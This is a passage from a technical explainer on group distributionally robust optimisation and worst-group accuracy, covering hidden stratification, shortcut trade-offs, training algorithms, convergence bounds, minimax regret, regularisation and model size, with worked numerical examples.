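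If a group's error rate is e, a subpopulation that makes up a fraction p of the group can have an error rate as high as e/p, or 100% if that is lower. For example, if a group has a 5% error rate, a tenth of its members could have a 50% error rate. This limit applies to intersections of recorded attributes, which a developer can at least check, and also to subpopulations that nobody has recorded.

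### Failures inside a group

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *hidden stratification* for data containing unrecognised subpopulations that can affect a model's performance. One of its examples is a model that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

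The researchers then labelled the test cases by whether they had a drain. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the cases had drains, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients already treated. The model was less reliable on untreated cases, which can be life-threatening. Grouping the X-rays by diagnosis and sex would not have separated untreated patients from treated ones.

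In a second dataset, a model found 98.1% of hip fractures overall, but only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of cervical fractures (those in the neck of the thigh bone). Both differences were statistically significant, but there were only 38 subtle fractures, so the model missed about four of them.

A hidden failure can also come from bad labels. On a dataset of limb X-rays marked "normal" or "abnormal", a model's AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Only 60% of those cases were originally labelled abnormal. Making this subpopulation a group would not correct its labels, and giving it more weight in training would also give more weight to the incorrect labels.

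In a later version of the paper, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) showed that the problem also occurs outside medicine. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 20 broad classes with five subclasses each, and trained a network to predict only the broad class. Accuracy on the worst subclass could be over 30 points below accuracy on the broad class as a whole. When they shuffled the subclass labels at random, the variance in accuracy between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so chance doesn't explain most of the variance. When they removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%.

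Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe two ways for people to find such subpopulations. Specialists can list the important ones in advance and label them in the test data, or an auditor can examine the model's errors for patterns, as the radiologist did. A list can omit a subpopulation or become outdated when a new treatment changes how X-rays look. An audit depends on the auditor noticing the pattern, which is harder when the subpopulation is rare. An algorithm can also search for clusters with high error, but someone still has to interpret the clusters.

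Training on an incomplete list of groups may leave an omitted group worse off than ERM would. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) includes a proposition that training on the known groups either gives some omitted group no improvement over ERM or allows a solution with a higher loss for that group. Training will not necessarily find the worse solution, but it has done so in experiments with two shortcuts.

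### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built the UrbanCars dataset, in which a model has to classify a car as urban (such as a sedan) or country (such as a truck). Each picture also has an urban or country background and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently given the type of car. Both match in 90.25% of pictures, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%. There are 4,000 training pictures per class, according to the paper's supplement, so neither matches in about ten pictures per class.

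The researchers reported gaps between accuracy on pictures distributed like the training data and accuracy on pictures with one or both mismatches. Subtracting these gaps gives the following accuracies:

| Training, with the attributes used for groups | Like the training data | Only background mismatched | Only object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no groups | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
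| Group DRO, background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

(The groups also use the car's label.)

Grouping by background raised accuracy on pictures with the wrong background from 82.3% to 91.8%, but reduced it on pictures with the wrong object from 86.4% to 69.1%. Grouping by object had the opposite effect. Three other methods that use labels for the shortcut showed the same pattern, so the trade-off isn't limited to group DRO.

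To see why this can happen, suppose the groups combine the car's label with the background, and a model uses only the object. The object matches the car 95% of the time in all four groups, so the model's error is 5% in each. A model that uses only the background has 100% error in two of the groups. Group DRO therefore strongly penalises reliance on the background, but a model can achieve a low worst-group loss by relying on the object.

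Grouping by only one shortcut still raised accuracy on pictures with both mismatches, the hardest kind, by over ten points, whichever shortcut was used. Grouping by both raised it to 75.2% but lowered accuracy on pictures like the training data by six points. The gaps for pictures with a single mismatch both shrank, but accuracy on pictures with only the wrong background was slightly lower than under ERM. A smaller gap can partly reflect worse performance on pictures like the training data.

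A developer can name both shortcuts only if someone has noticed them. Li and colleagues found a new one in ImageNet after researchers had been using the dataset for over a decade. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks had learned to associate watermarks with cartons. Adding a faint watermark to every test picture reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%.

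### Seeking guarantees for many groups at once

One reply to these failures is to protect a very large family of overlapping groups, so that the developer doesn't have to pick the few that matter. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, and Tosh and Hsu (2022), in *Simple and Near-Optimal Algorithms for Hidden Stratification and Multi-Group Learning*, developed this approach, known as multi-group learning. Given a family of groups G and a set of candidate models H, the goal is a predictor f such that, for every group g in G,

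loss of f on g ≤ (lowest loss on g of any model in H) + ε

The *excess loss* of f on a group is its loss there minus the lowest loss that any candidate achieves on that group. Group DRO minimises the largest group loss rather than the largest excess loss, so one very difficult group can dominate training. The multi-group condition requires only that f do nearly as well on each group as a model chosen specifically for that group.

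One of Tosh and Hsu's algorithms starts with the candidate that has the lowest average loss. It then looks for a group g and a candidate h whose average loss on g is lower than the current predictor's by more than ε. If it finds such a pair, it changes the predictor to use h for examples in g and the old predictor for everything else. It repeats the search until no such pair remains. Each change lowers the overall average loss by more than ε times g's share of the population. So if losses lie between 0 and 1 and every group has a share of at least γ, the algorithm makes at most 1/(γε) changes, which is 1,000 when γ = 5% and ε = 2%.

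For a finite family of groups, the number of examples needed in each group grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so protecting a million groups needn't require a million times as much data. But each group must have enough examples, and the distribution within each group must stay the same when the predictor is used. Finding a group on which the predictor does badly can also be computationally hard when the family is large and complex. Kearns and colleagues showed that a closely related search is as hard, in the worst case, as a learning problem known to be difficult.

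The family of groups must also include the subpopulation on which the predictor fails, or one close to it, and the predictor must be able to determine from the input alone whether an example belongs to a group. The second requirement allows intersections of recorded attributes, such as older women, but excludes groups defined using the label.

On Waterbirds, the predictor could therefore have a group for pictures with a land background, but not one for waterbirds on land. Answering "landbird" for every land picture has a training error of only 1.6%, compared with 10% for the bird model. Multi-group learning would not require replacing the background rule with the bird model, even though the rule misclassifies every waterbird on land.

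## The minimax objective and how to train on it

Once the developer has chosen the groups, training needs a single number to minimise. Let θ stand for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), L_g(θ) for its average loss on group g, and m for the number of groups. The adversary chooses a weight q_g for each group. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. A population with these proportions has an average loss of Σ q_g L_g(θ), and group DRO looks for the parameters that make the worst such average as small as possible:

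minimise over θ: max over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ)

A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so for any choice of weights

Σ q_g L_g(θ) ≤ max over g of L_g(θ)

The adversary reaches this limit by putting all the weight on the group with the largest loss. With three groups, the possible weights form a triangle with one group at each corner, and the maximum is always at a corner. (If two groups tie for the largest loss, every mixture of the two reaches it as well.) The objective is therefore the same as

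minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

This second form is awkward to minimise directly, although it looks simpler. Manoj and Patel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*, point out that the derivative of a maximum is not well defined where the worst group changes, and the best model is often at such a point.

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ, and its loss is θ² on group A and 4(1 − θ)² on group B. The larger of the two losses is smallest at θ = 2/3, where both equal 4/9. A method that always trains on the worst group keeps jumping across this point, because it trains on B and raises θ when θ is just below 2/3, then trains on A and lowers θ when θ is just above. Weights of 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B make the two groups' gradients cancel at θ = 2/3. So the weights that keep training at the solution may be a mixture, even though a corner,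 which puts all the weight on one group, is always among the adversary's best replies to a given model.

### One training step

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues stores the weights q alongside the parameters and changes both a little at each step:

1. Pick a group g at random, with equal probability for every group, then pick a random example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on that example and multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size set by the developer.
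3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Move the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on the example, scaling the move by the group's new weight: θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ. Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η_θ is a second step size.

Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.2 and 1.0, η_q is 0.5, and, for simplicity, both weights update at once. The first weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.1 = 0.553 and the second 0.5 × e^0.5 = 0.824. Dividing by their sum, 1.377, gives new weights of about 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses stayed the same, the second group's weight would be 0.69 after two updates and 0.88 after five. In practice, the extra weight makes the parameter steps favour the second group, so its loss tends to fall and its weight grows more slowly.

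The actual algorithm raises only the weight of the group it has just sampled. That weight rises to 0.62 if it samples the second group and to 0.52 if it samples the first, which has the lower loss. A single step can therefore shift weight toward the group with the lower loss, but over many steps the group with the higher loss gains more.

If the weights start equal, each is proportional to the exponential of η_q times the sum of all the losses sampled from that group so far. With a small step size, one odd example therefore changes the weights only slightly. No weight reaches zero, so a group can regain weight if its loss rises later. Sagawa and colleagues found that Oren and colleagues' earlier algorithm, which instead picked the groups with the worst average loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use small batches and add momentum to the parameter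 steps. The running time differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5% for the same number of passes through the data.

### What the convergence bound says

Sagawa and colleagues proved a limit on how far the algorithm can be from the best solution after T steps. The limit applies to the average of the parameter values over all the steps. Take the largest group loss of this averaged model and subtract the lowest value that any allowed parameters could reach. The expected gap is at most

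2m √(10 (B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m) / T)

B_Θ limits the size of the parameters, B_∇ limits how steeply the loss can change with them, and B_ℓ is the highest possible loss. The proof assumes the loss is *convex* in the parameters, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. This is true of logistic regression but not of deep networks.

The bound also applies only to the distributions the algorithm samples from. If the algorithm samples repeatedly from a fixed training set, the bound covers only the training loss. A network can have a very low training loss on a small group and still fail on new examples from that group.

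The guaranteed gap is roughly proportional to m/√T, so doubling the number of groups, m, requires slightly more than four times as many steps for the same guarantee. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, trace the factor m to the way the algorithm samples. It observes the loss of only one group at each step and must multiply that loss by m for the estimate to be correct on average. With 64 groups, a group whose loss is always 0.5 would have an estimated loss of 32 in one step out of 64 and zero in the others. Because the estimate varies this much, the algorithm needs many more steps.

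Their first remedy is to draw one example from every group at each step. This costs m examples per step but removes the factor m from the error, so the total number of examples grows with m log m instead of m² log m. To compare the two guarantees, set every constant in both bounds to 1 and ask for a gap of at most 0.1:

| Method | Growth in examples needed for a gap of ε | 4 groups | 64 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
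| Sagawa and colleagues | m² log m / ε² | 153,000 | 84.5 million |
| Zhang and colleagues | m log m / ε² | 38,000 | 1.3 million |

These figures are upper limits, and a particular problem may need far fewer examples. The growth rate cannot be improved much further, because Soma and colleagues (2022) proved that any method needs at least on the order of m/ε² examples for some problems of this kind.

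Zhang and colleagues also give a version that draws a single example per step and needs a total of the same order. It picks group g with probability q_g, so groups with large weights come up more often and the parameter step needs no further weighting. Choosing the weights then becomes a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the result only for that option. When losses lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm multiplies the picked group's weight by

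exp(−η_q (1 − ℓ) / (q_g + γ))

and renormalises. A low loss therefore reduces the weight sharply, and a loss of 1 leaves it unchanged before renormalisation. Dividing by q_g makes up for how seldom the algorithm picks groups with small weights. The small constant γ keeps the result from becoming enormous when q_g is tiny, at the cost of a slight bias.

Haghtalab and colleagues (2022) had tried a different way to reduce the number of examples. They drew one example from each group and reused them for m steps to estimate the group losses, so each step needed only two new examples on average. Zhang and colleagues found a gap in the proof. By the third step, the model depends on the reused examples, so its loss on each one is no longer an unbiased estimate of its loss on that group. According to Zhang and colleagues, Haghtalab and colleagues responded in 2023 by adding a bandit algorithm to their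 method.

All these results assume that the algorithm can draw as many examples as it likes from every group. For groups with fixed and unequal numbers of examples, Zhang and colleagues draw larger batches from larger groups and multiply each group's loss by its own scale factor. Under this modified objective, the error bound for group i is of the order of

(1/n_min + 1/√n_i) log m

where n_i is the size of the group and n_min the size of the smallest one. For the 3,498 landbirds on land in Waterbirds, the two terms in brackets are 0.018 and 0.017. The presence of a group with only 56 pictures therefore roughly doubles the bound for a group 62 times as large.

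The available guarantees are weaker for deep networks. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (Khan and Xu, 2026) compares results for minimax problems that aren't convex in the parameters. These results bound how many examples a method needs to get near a *stationary point*, where small changes to the parameters or the group weights make almost no immediate improvement for either player. A model at such a point can still have a much higher worst-group loss than the best model, so the evidence that group DRO trains deep networks well is experimental.

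### Separate machines, private data and linear regression

Three papers from 2026 adapt the objective to settings where the basic algorithm is unsuitable or slow. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats each machine in a network as a group. The machines do not share their data, and they exchange information only with their neighbours. In one version, a small central server stores the weights. Each round, every machine sends the server one number, its current loss, and receives its own weight. The other version has no server, and every machine stores its own copy of the weights.

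The worst-group loss of machine 1's model depends on its loss on machine 2's data, but neither machine has both the model and the data. The proof therefore substitutes the loss of machine 2's model on that data and adds a term for how much the two models differ. For convex losses, Bai and colleagues show that after T rounds the worst-group loss of each machine's averaged model is within order √((log m)/T) of the best possible. Earlier decentralised methods had guarantees only for the average of all the machines' models, which no machine holds, and only for an objective with an added penalty on the weights.

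*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) combines group DRO with *differential privacy*, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any single training example. The standard private method caps the length of each example's gradient ("clipping") and adds random noise to the sum. Clipping the weighted gradients can undo the group weights. If the four Waterbirds groups have equal weights, for example, training balances their sizes by multiplying the gradient of a waterbird on land by 21.4 and that of a landbird on land by 0.34. If both gradients have a length of 0.5 and the maximum is 1, the weighted lengths are 10.7 and 0.17, and clipping shortens the first to 1. The example from the rare group then counts only about six times as much as the one from the common group, instead of 62 times.

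Cairney-Leeming and colleagues fill each batch according to the group weights instead of multiplying the gradients, so a group with a weight of 0.25 supplies a quarter of the examples. Sampling a small group this often increases the privacy risk to each of its members, so the method must clip that group's gradients to a shorter length to give the same privacy guarantee. They report substantially higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods, with no loss of average accuracy. The guarantee protects an example's features and label but not its group membership.

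For linear regression with squared error, Manoj and Patel reduce the number of iterations when there are many groups. With m groups and a relative error of ε, a standard *interior-point method* takes on the order of √m log(1/ε) iterations, each of which solves a system of linear equations. Duplicating every group raises this count, even though the problem is unchanged. Manoj and Patel's algorithm takes on the order of min(r, m)^(1/3) / ε^(2/3) iterations, where r is the number of linearly independent features. Once there are more groups than features, adding groups hardly affects the count. With 10,000 groups, 20 features and an answer within 10% of the best, the formulas give 230 iterations for the interior-point method and 13 for theirs. These figures leave out constants and a logarithm that the full bound raises to the power 14/3, so they are a better guide to how the counts grow than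 to running time.

### Why fixed weights are not equivalent

A developer could fix the group weights in advance and minimise the weighted average loss, with no adversary. Developers commonly weight each example by the inverse of its group's size, so that every group counts equally. In the earlier one-parameter example, equal weights lead to θ = 0.8, with losses of 0.64 on group A and 0.16 on group B, whereas group DRO reaches 0.44 on both. Equal weights favour B too much because its loss changes more steeply. With weights of 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B, ordinary minimisation finds the same model as group DRO.

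Sagawa and colleagues proved that such weights always exist if the loss is continuous and convex in the parameters, and if the set of allowed parameters and the uncertainty set are both convex and compact (roughly, closed and bounded, with no gaps or dents). Under these conditions, an adversary who has to announce the weights before seeing the model can force as high a loss as one who chooses them afterwards. If the adversary announces the best weights and the learner chooses the group DRO model, neither can gain by changing their choice alone. The group DRO model therefore minimises the average loss under those weights.

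However, other models may also minimise the weighted average loss. Suppose one group's loss is θ and the other's is 1 − θ, for θ between 0 and 1. With equal weights, every model has an average loss of 0.5, but only θ = 0.5 is the group DRO solution. At θ = 0, the second group has a loss of 1. The proof also doesn't provide an easier way to find the weights, since they depend on the solution to the original problem.

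If the loss isn't convex, there may be no suitable weights at all. Sagawa and colleagues show this with just two data points and a model with one parameter. The best worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. Three candidate models are enough to show how this can happen:

| Model | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
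| First specialist | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second specialist | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The compromise has a weighted loss of 0.6 under any weights. The first specialist has a weighted loss of at most 0.5 if point 1 has at least half the weight, and otherwise the second specialist does. So whatever the weights, one of the specialists has a lower weighted loss than the compromise. This could not happen with a convex loss, because averaging the two specialists' parameters would give a model with a loss of at most 0.5 on both points, lower than the compromise's 0.6.

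The compromise does score better under group DRO's objective, but the training algorithm may not find it. Under some regularity conditions, the best model is a stationary point of some weighted loss, though not necessarily a minimum. The difference may also be modest on real data. Balancing the groups came fairly close to group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA.

### When one group is harder than another

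Minimising the largest group loss is sometimes the wrong goal. Suppose no model can get the error on group A below 30%, perhaps because many of its labels are close to random. A model with 30% error on A and 2% on group B then scores the same under the objective as a model with 30% on A and 20% on B, even though the first is clearly better. If A's error could fall to 29.9%, a model with 29.9% error on both groups would score better than the first model, although its error would be only 0.1 points lower on A and 27.9 points higher on B.

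The same problem appears in the training algorithm. With equal starting weights and a step size of 0.5, B's weight falls below 0.1% after 50 updates of both weights if the losses stay at 0.30 and 0.02. B then has almost no effect on the parameter steps, and its loss can rise a long way before B regains much weight.

One response is to give some weight to groups other than the worst. Zhang and colleagues propose minimising the average of the k highest group losses. If k is 2 and any other groups have lower errors than B, the two models score 16% and 25%, so this objective favours the better one. For linear regression, Manoj and Patel raise each group's mean squared error to the power p/2 before averaging. With p = 2 this is the ordinary average over groups, and as p grows it approaches the worst-group objective. Both approaches compare raw losses, so a group with very noisy labels still has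 more influence simply because of the noise.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, change what the adversary maximises. As in multi-group learning, they use the excess loss, also called *regret*, which developers of language models also use to choose mixtures of training text. If L*_g is the lowest loss that any candidate model reaches on group g, the objective becomes

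minimise over θ: max over g of (L_g(θ) − L*_g)

If the lowest possible errors are 30% on A and 2% on B, the first model has no excess error on either group, while the second has 18 points of excess error on B. The first model therefore minimises the maximum regret.

Checking single groups is also enough for excess loss. One model chosen for a mixture of groups cannot have a lower average loss than a separate best model for each group. The excess loss on a mixture is therefore at most the weighted average of the groups' excess losses, which cannot exceed the largest of them. Since L*_g is a fixed number for each group, a developer could use Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm and subtract L*_g from the group's loss in the weight update. In the worked example, suppose the losses of 0.2 and 1.0 have lowest possible values of 0.1 and 0.95. The excess losses are then 0.1 and 0.05, and the new weights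 are about 0.506 and 0.494. The group with the lower loss now gets slightly more weight because it has more room to improve. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) is about training methods for this kind of objective.

Agarwal and Zhang show how far apart the two objectives can be with a problem in which a model predicts one number for everyone. In the first group, the true value is always 0.1. In the second, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even the best prediction, 0.5, has an average squared error of 0.25. There are only two candidate predictions:

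| Prediction | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Largest loss | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO chooses 0.6, which lowers the loss on the noisy second group by 0.03 but raises it on the first by 0.21. Minimax regret chooses 0.3. Most of the second group's loss is noise that neither prediction can remove, and minimax regret cancels it by subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss.

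Minimax regret can also make the worse choice. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models, shown here with a small constant in their example set to 0.01:

| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Largest loss | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret chooses model 2 because its largest excess loss is 0.01 lower than model 3's. But DRO would choose model 3, which is far better on group 2 and almost as good on group 1. Model 1 causes the problem by setting a standard of zero loss on group 1, which no model can approach without failing on group 2. Agarwal and Zhang note that such a standard may result from overfitting.

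Minimax regret requires an estimate of the lowest possible loss on each group. Agarwal and Zhang's version for finite data uses the lowest loss that any candidate model achieves on the training examples, reweighted to match each distribution. But a large network may be able to memorise all the examples in a group, including those with wrong labels. If it can do this for every group, the estimates are all zero, so the excess loss equals the ordinary loss and the objective reduces to that of group DRO.

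Estimating the lowest loss on held-out examples avoids this, but the estimate is unreliable for small groups. Suppose the lowest possible error on A is 30% and the developer estimates it as 20%. Even the best model then appears to have an excess error of 10 points on A. If the estimate for B is correct at 2%, the objective doesn't distinguish between models with errors of 2% and 12% on B. If the estimate for A is too high, an avoidable failure on A looks unavoidable.

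Agarwal and Zhang prove a guarantee for finite data. In simplified form, the largest excess loss of the trained model is at most the best achievable value plus a term of the order of B/√n, where n is the number of training examples and B is the largest weight any example can receive. A population made up entirely of waterbirds on land requires a weight of 4,795/56, or about 86, on each of those 56 pictures. B/√n is then about 1.2 before any constants, so the bound guarantees nothing for a loss that lies between 0 and 1.

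Even a perfect estimate of the lowest loss depends on the available data and candidate models. If a hospital keeps poorer records for patients in group A, 30% may be the lowest error that any model can reach from those records. A model with 30% error on A would then have zero excess error, although better records could lower its error. A developer who trains on excess loss should therefore also check each group's ordinary loss before deciding whether the model is good enough to use.

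## Preventing overfitting to small groups

Group DRO uses only the losses on the training examples. A large network can bring those losses close to zero in every group, which leaves almost nothing to improve.

Losses can't be negative, so if the average training loss is zero, every example and every group has zero loss, and the model is optimal for both ERM and group DRO. If the average is merely small, a group's loss can be at most the average divided by the group's share of the data. The 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1/86 of the training data, so an average log loss of 0.0001 limits their training loss to less than 0.009. The group weights also barely change, because each is multiplied by exp(η_q ℓ), which is close to 1 when ℓ is near zero.

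The same model may still do badly on new waterbirds on land if it has only memorised the 56 in the training set. A group's *generalisation gap* is the difference between the model's loss on new examples from that group and its loss on the group's training examples. This gap tends to be largest for small groups.

### Group DRO with and without regularisation

*Regularisation* means any measure that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues tested two forms of it in 2019. The first adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss as a penalty. The second, *early stopping*, ends training after a few passes through the data.

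The experiments used a pretrained ResNet-50 for the images and the pretrained language model BERT for MultiNLI. Standard training lasted 300 passes over the data on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. With early stopping, training lasted one pass on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI. The usual penalty for ResNet-50 was λ = 0.0001, and the strong penalty was λ = 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

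| Dataset and regularisation | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
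| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

(With early stopping, test accuracy is sometimes higher than training accuracy. This may be because the training figure includes predictions from early in the single pass.)

The pattern is clearest on CelebA, where ERM and group DRO both fit nearly every training picture under standard training but reach only 41.1% accuracy on the worst group in the test set. With the strong penalty, neither method can fit every training picture. ERM's errors fall mostly in the rare group, where they barely affect the average. Group DRO keeps training accuracy high in every group, and most of that accuracy carries over to new pictures because the penalty also narrows the generalisation gap.

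Regularisation without group DRO reduced worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with the strong penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping.

Sagawa and colleagues write that the two methods "perform similarly" under standard training, but on Waterbirds the worst-group accuracy was 76.9% for group DRO and 60.0% for ERM. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, with 642 test pictures, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the choice of test pictures doesn't explain the difference. The paper gives only one result for each method here, so the difference could still partly reflect variation between training runs. The zero-loss argument doesn't rule out a real difference, because two models can both be optimal on the training data and still disagree about new pictures.

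The best form of regularisation depends on the network. For BERT, only early stopping helped. The researchers also tried seven penalties from 0.01 to 10, but worst-group accuracy stayed about the same or fell.

Sagawa and colleagues also tuned each method separately. Group DRO then reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ERM. The figures were 88.9% and 47.8% on CelebA, and 77.7% and 66.4% on MultiNLI. Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ERM's.

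### Adjusting for group size

Even with the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training. For the largest group, the drop was 1.0 point. Equal training losses would therefore lead to unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues added an estimate of each group's generalisation gap to its training loss:

minimise over θ: max over g of (L_g(θ) + C/√n_g)

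Here n_g is the number of training examples in the group, and the developer chooses C. The square root comes from theoretical limits on generalisation gaps, many of which shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The adjustment for the smallest and largest Waterbirds groups is:

| C | 56 waterbirds on land | 3,498 landbirds on land | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.134 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
| 2 | 0.267 | 0.034 | 0.233 |
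| 4 | 0.535 | 0.068 | 0.467 |

With C = 2, waterbirds on land count as the worse of these two groups until their training loss is 0.233 below that of landbirds on land. The adjustment doesn't depend on the parameters, so it doesn't directly affect any group's gradient and works only by changing which group gets the most weight. It would have no effect in ERM, which has no group weights to change.

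The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. C = 2 gave the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. With C = 4, the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%, and average accuracy hardly changed. CelebA's smallest group has 1,387 pictures, so for the same C, the difference in adjustment between its smallest and largest groups is only a fifth as large as on Waterbirds. The generalisation gaps of CelebA's groups were also more alike.

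The formula uses only the size of a group, so it treats an easy group of 56 examples the same as a difficult group of the same size. It also can't replace regularisation. A model with zero training loss in every group is still optimal after the adjustment, because the loss can't go below zero.

### Do larger models do worse on small groups?

An *overparameterised* model has more than enough parameters to fit every training example. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They used fixed weights that made every group count equally, instead of group DRO. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to reach zero training error had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, they trained a simple classifier on random combinations of a fixed network's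 features. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations, while models with zero training error had errors of at least 42.4%. Average error fell as the models grew.

One explanation is that when many models fit the training data perfectly, training tends to find one that memorises few examples. On Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background has to memorise 240 exceptions, while one that relies on features of the bird that give the wrong answer 10% of the time has to memorise about 480. Training therefore tends to favour the background, even though it is useless for the rare groups.

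The researchers proved a version of this for a linear classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features that can single out individual examples. In this setting, training finds the *maximum-margin classifier*, which separates the two classes by the widest possible gap. This is also the classifier with the smallest parameters that keeps every example a fixed distance from the boundary. Memorising an example requires weight on its noise features, which makes the parameters larger. A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only examples where the attribute and label disagree, but one that uses the core feature has to memorise a fraction of the whole dataset.

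With enough noise features, the worst-group error is at least two thirds, while without any it can be below a quarter. But the theorem requires the attribute to match the label in at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, compared with 95% on Waterbirds. The effect was milder in simulations where 90% of examples matched. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, and very large models had about 55%. When half the examples matched, larger models did better on the worst group.

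This suggests removing examples from the large groups. Keeping 56 pictures from each Waterbirds group leaves 224. A model that classifies by background gets 112 of these wrong, while a model that classifies by the bird with 10% error gets about 22 wrong, so relying on the bird now requires less memorising than relying on the background. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the smallest network trained on all the data with balanced weights. Their average errors were almost the same.

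In *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) replied that large models needn't be trained in a fundamentally different way. In some settings, they traced the bias against small groups to the network's last layer. They corrected it after training, either by retraining that layer on the features the network had already learned or by changing the threshold for choosing a class. With such a correction, larger models could improve both average and worst-group performance. The earlier layers had evidently learned useful features, as they had in the BREEDS experiments.

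How well last-layer retraining works still depends on the data used for it. The original method requires equal numbers of held-out examples from every group. Some later versions work without group labels, but *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) attributes their success mainly to the held-out data becoming more balanced between groups as a side effect.

*How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) challenges the 2020 finding that larger networks harm the worst group. In its theoretical model with two groups, adding parameters generally improves performance on the minority or leaves it stable. The paper also describes experiments with various architectures in which larger networks never harmed the worst group. Those experiments used ERM. In the 2020 experiments, larger networks did harm when the researchers gave the groups equal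 weight, but under ERM worst-group error was high at every size. A smaller network is therefore not a reliable remedy, and both papers support balancing the data by removing examples from the majority.

### When the weights stop mattering

The weights in the 2020 theory stay fixed during training. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, allowed them to change at every step, as they do in group DRO. For a linear model with squared error and more parameters than examples, they proved that any such method that reaches zero training loss ends at the same model as ERM. (The training inputs must be linearly independent, and both methods must start from the same point.)

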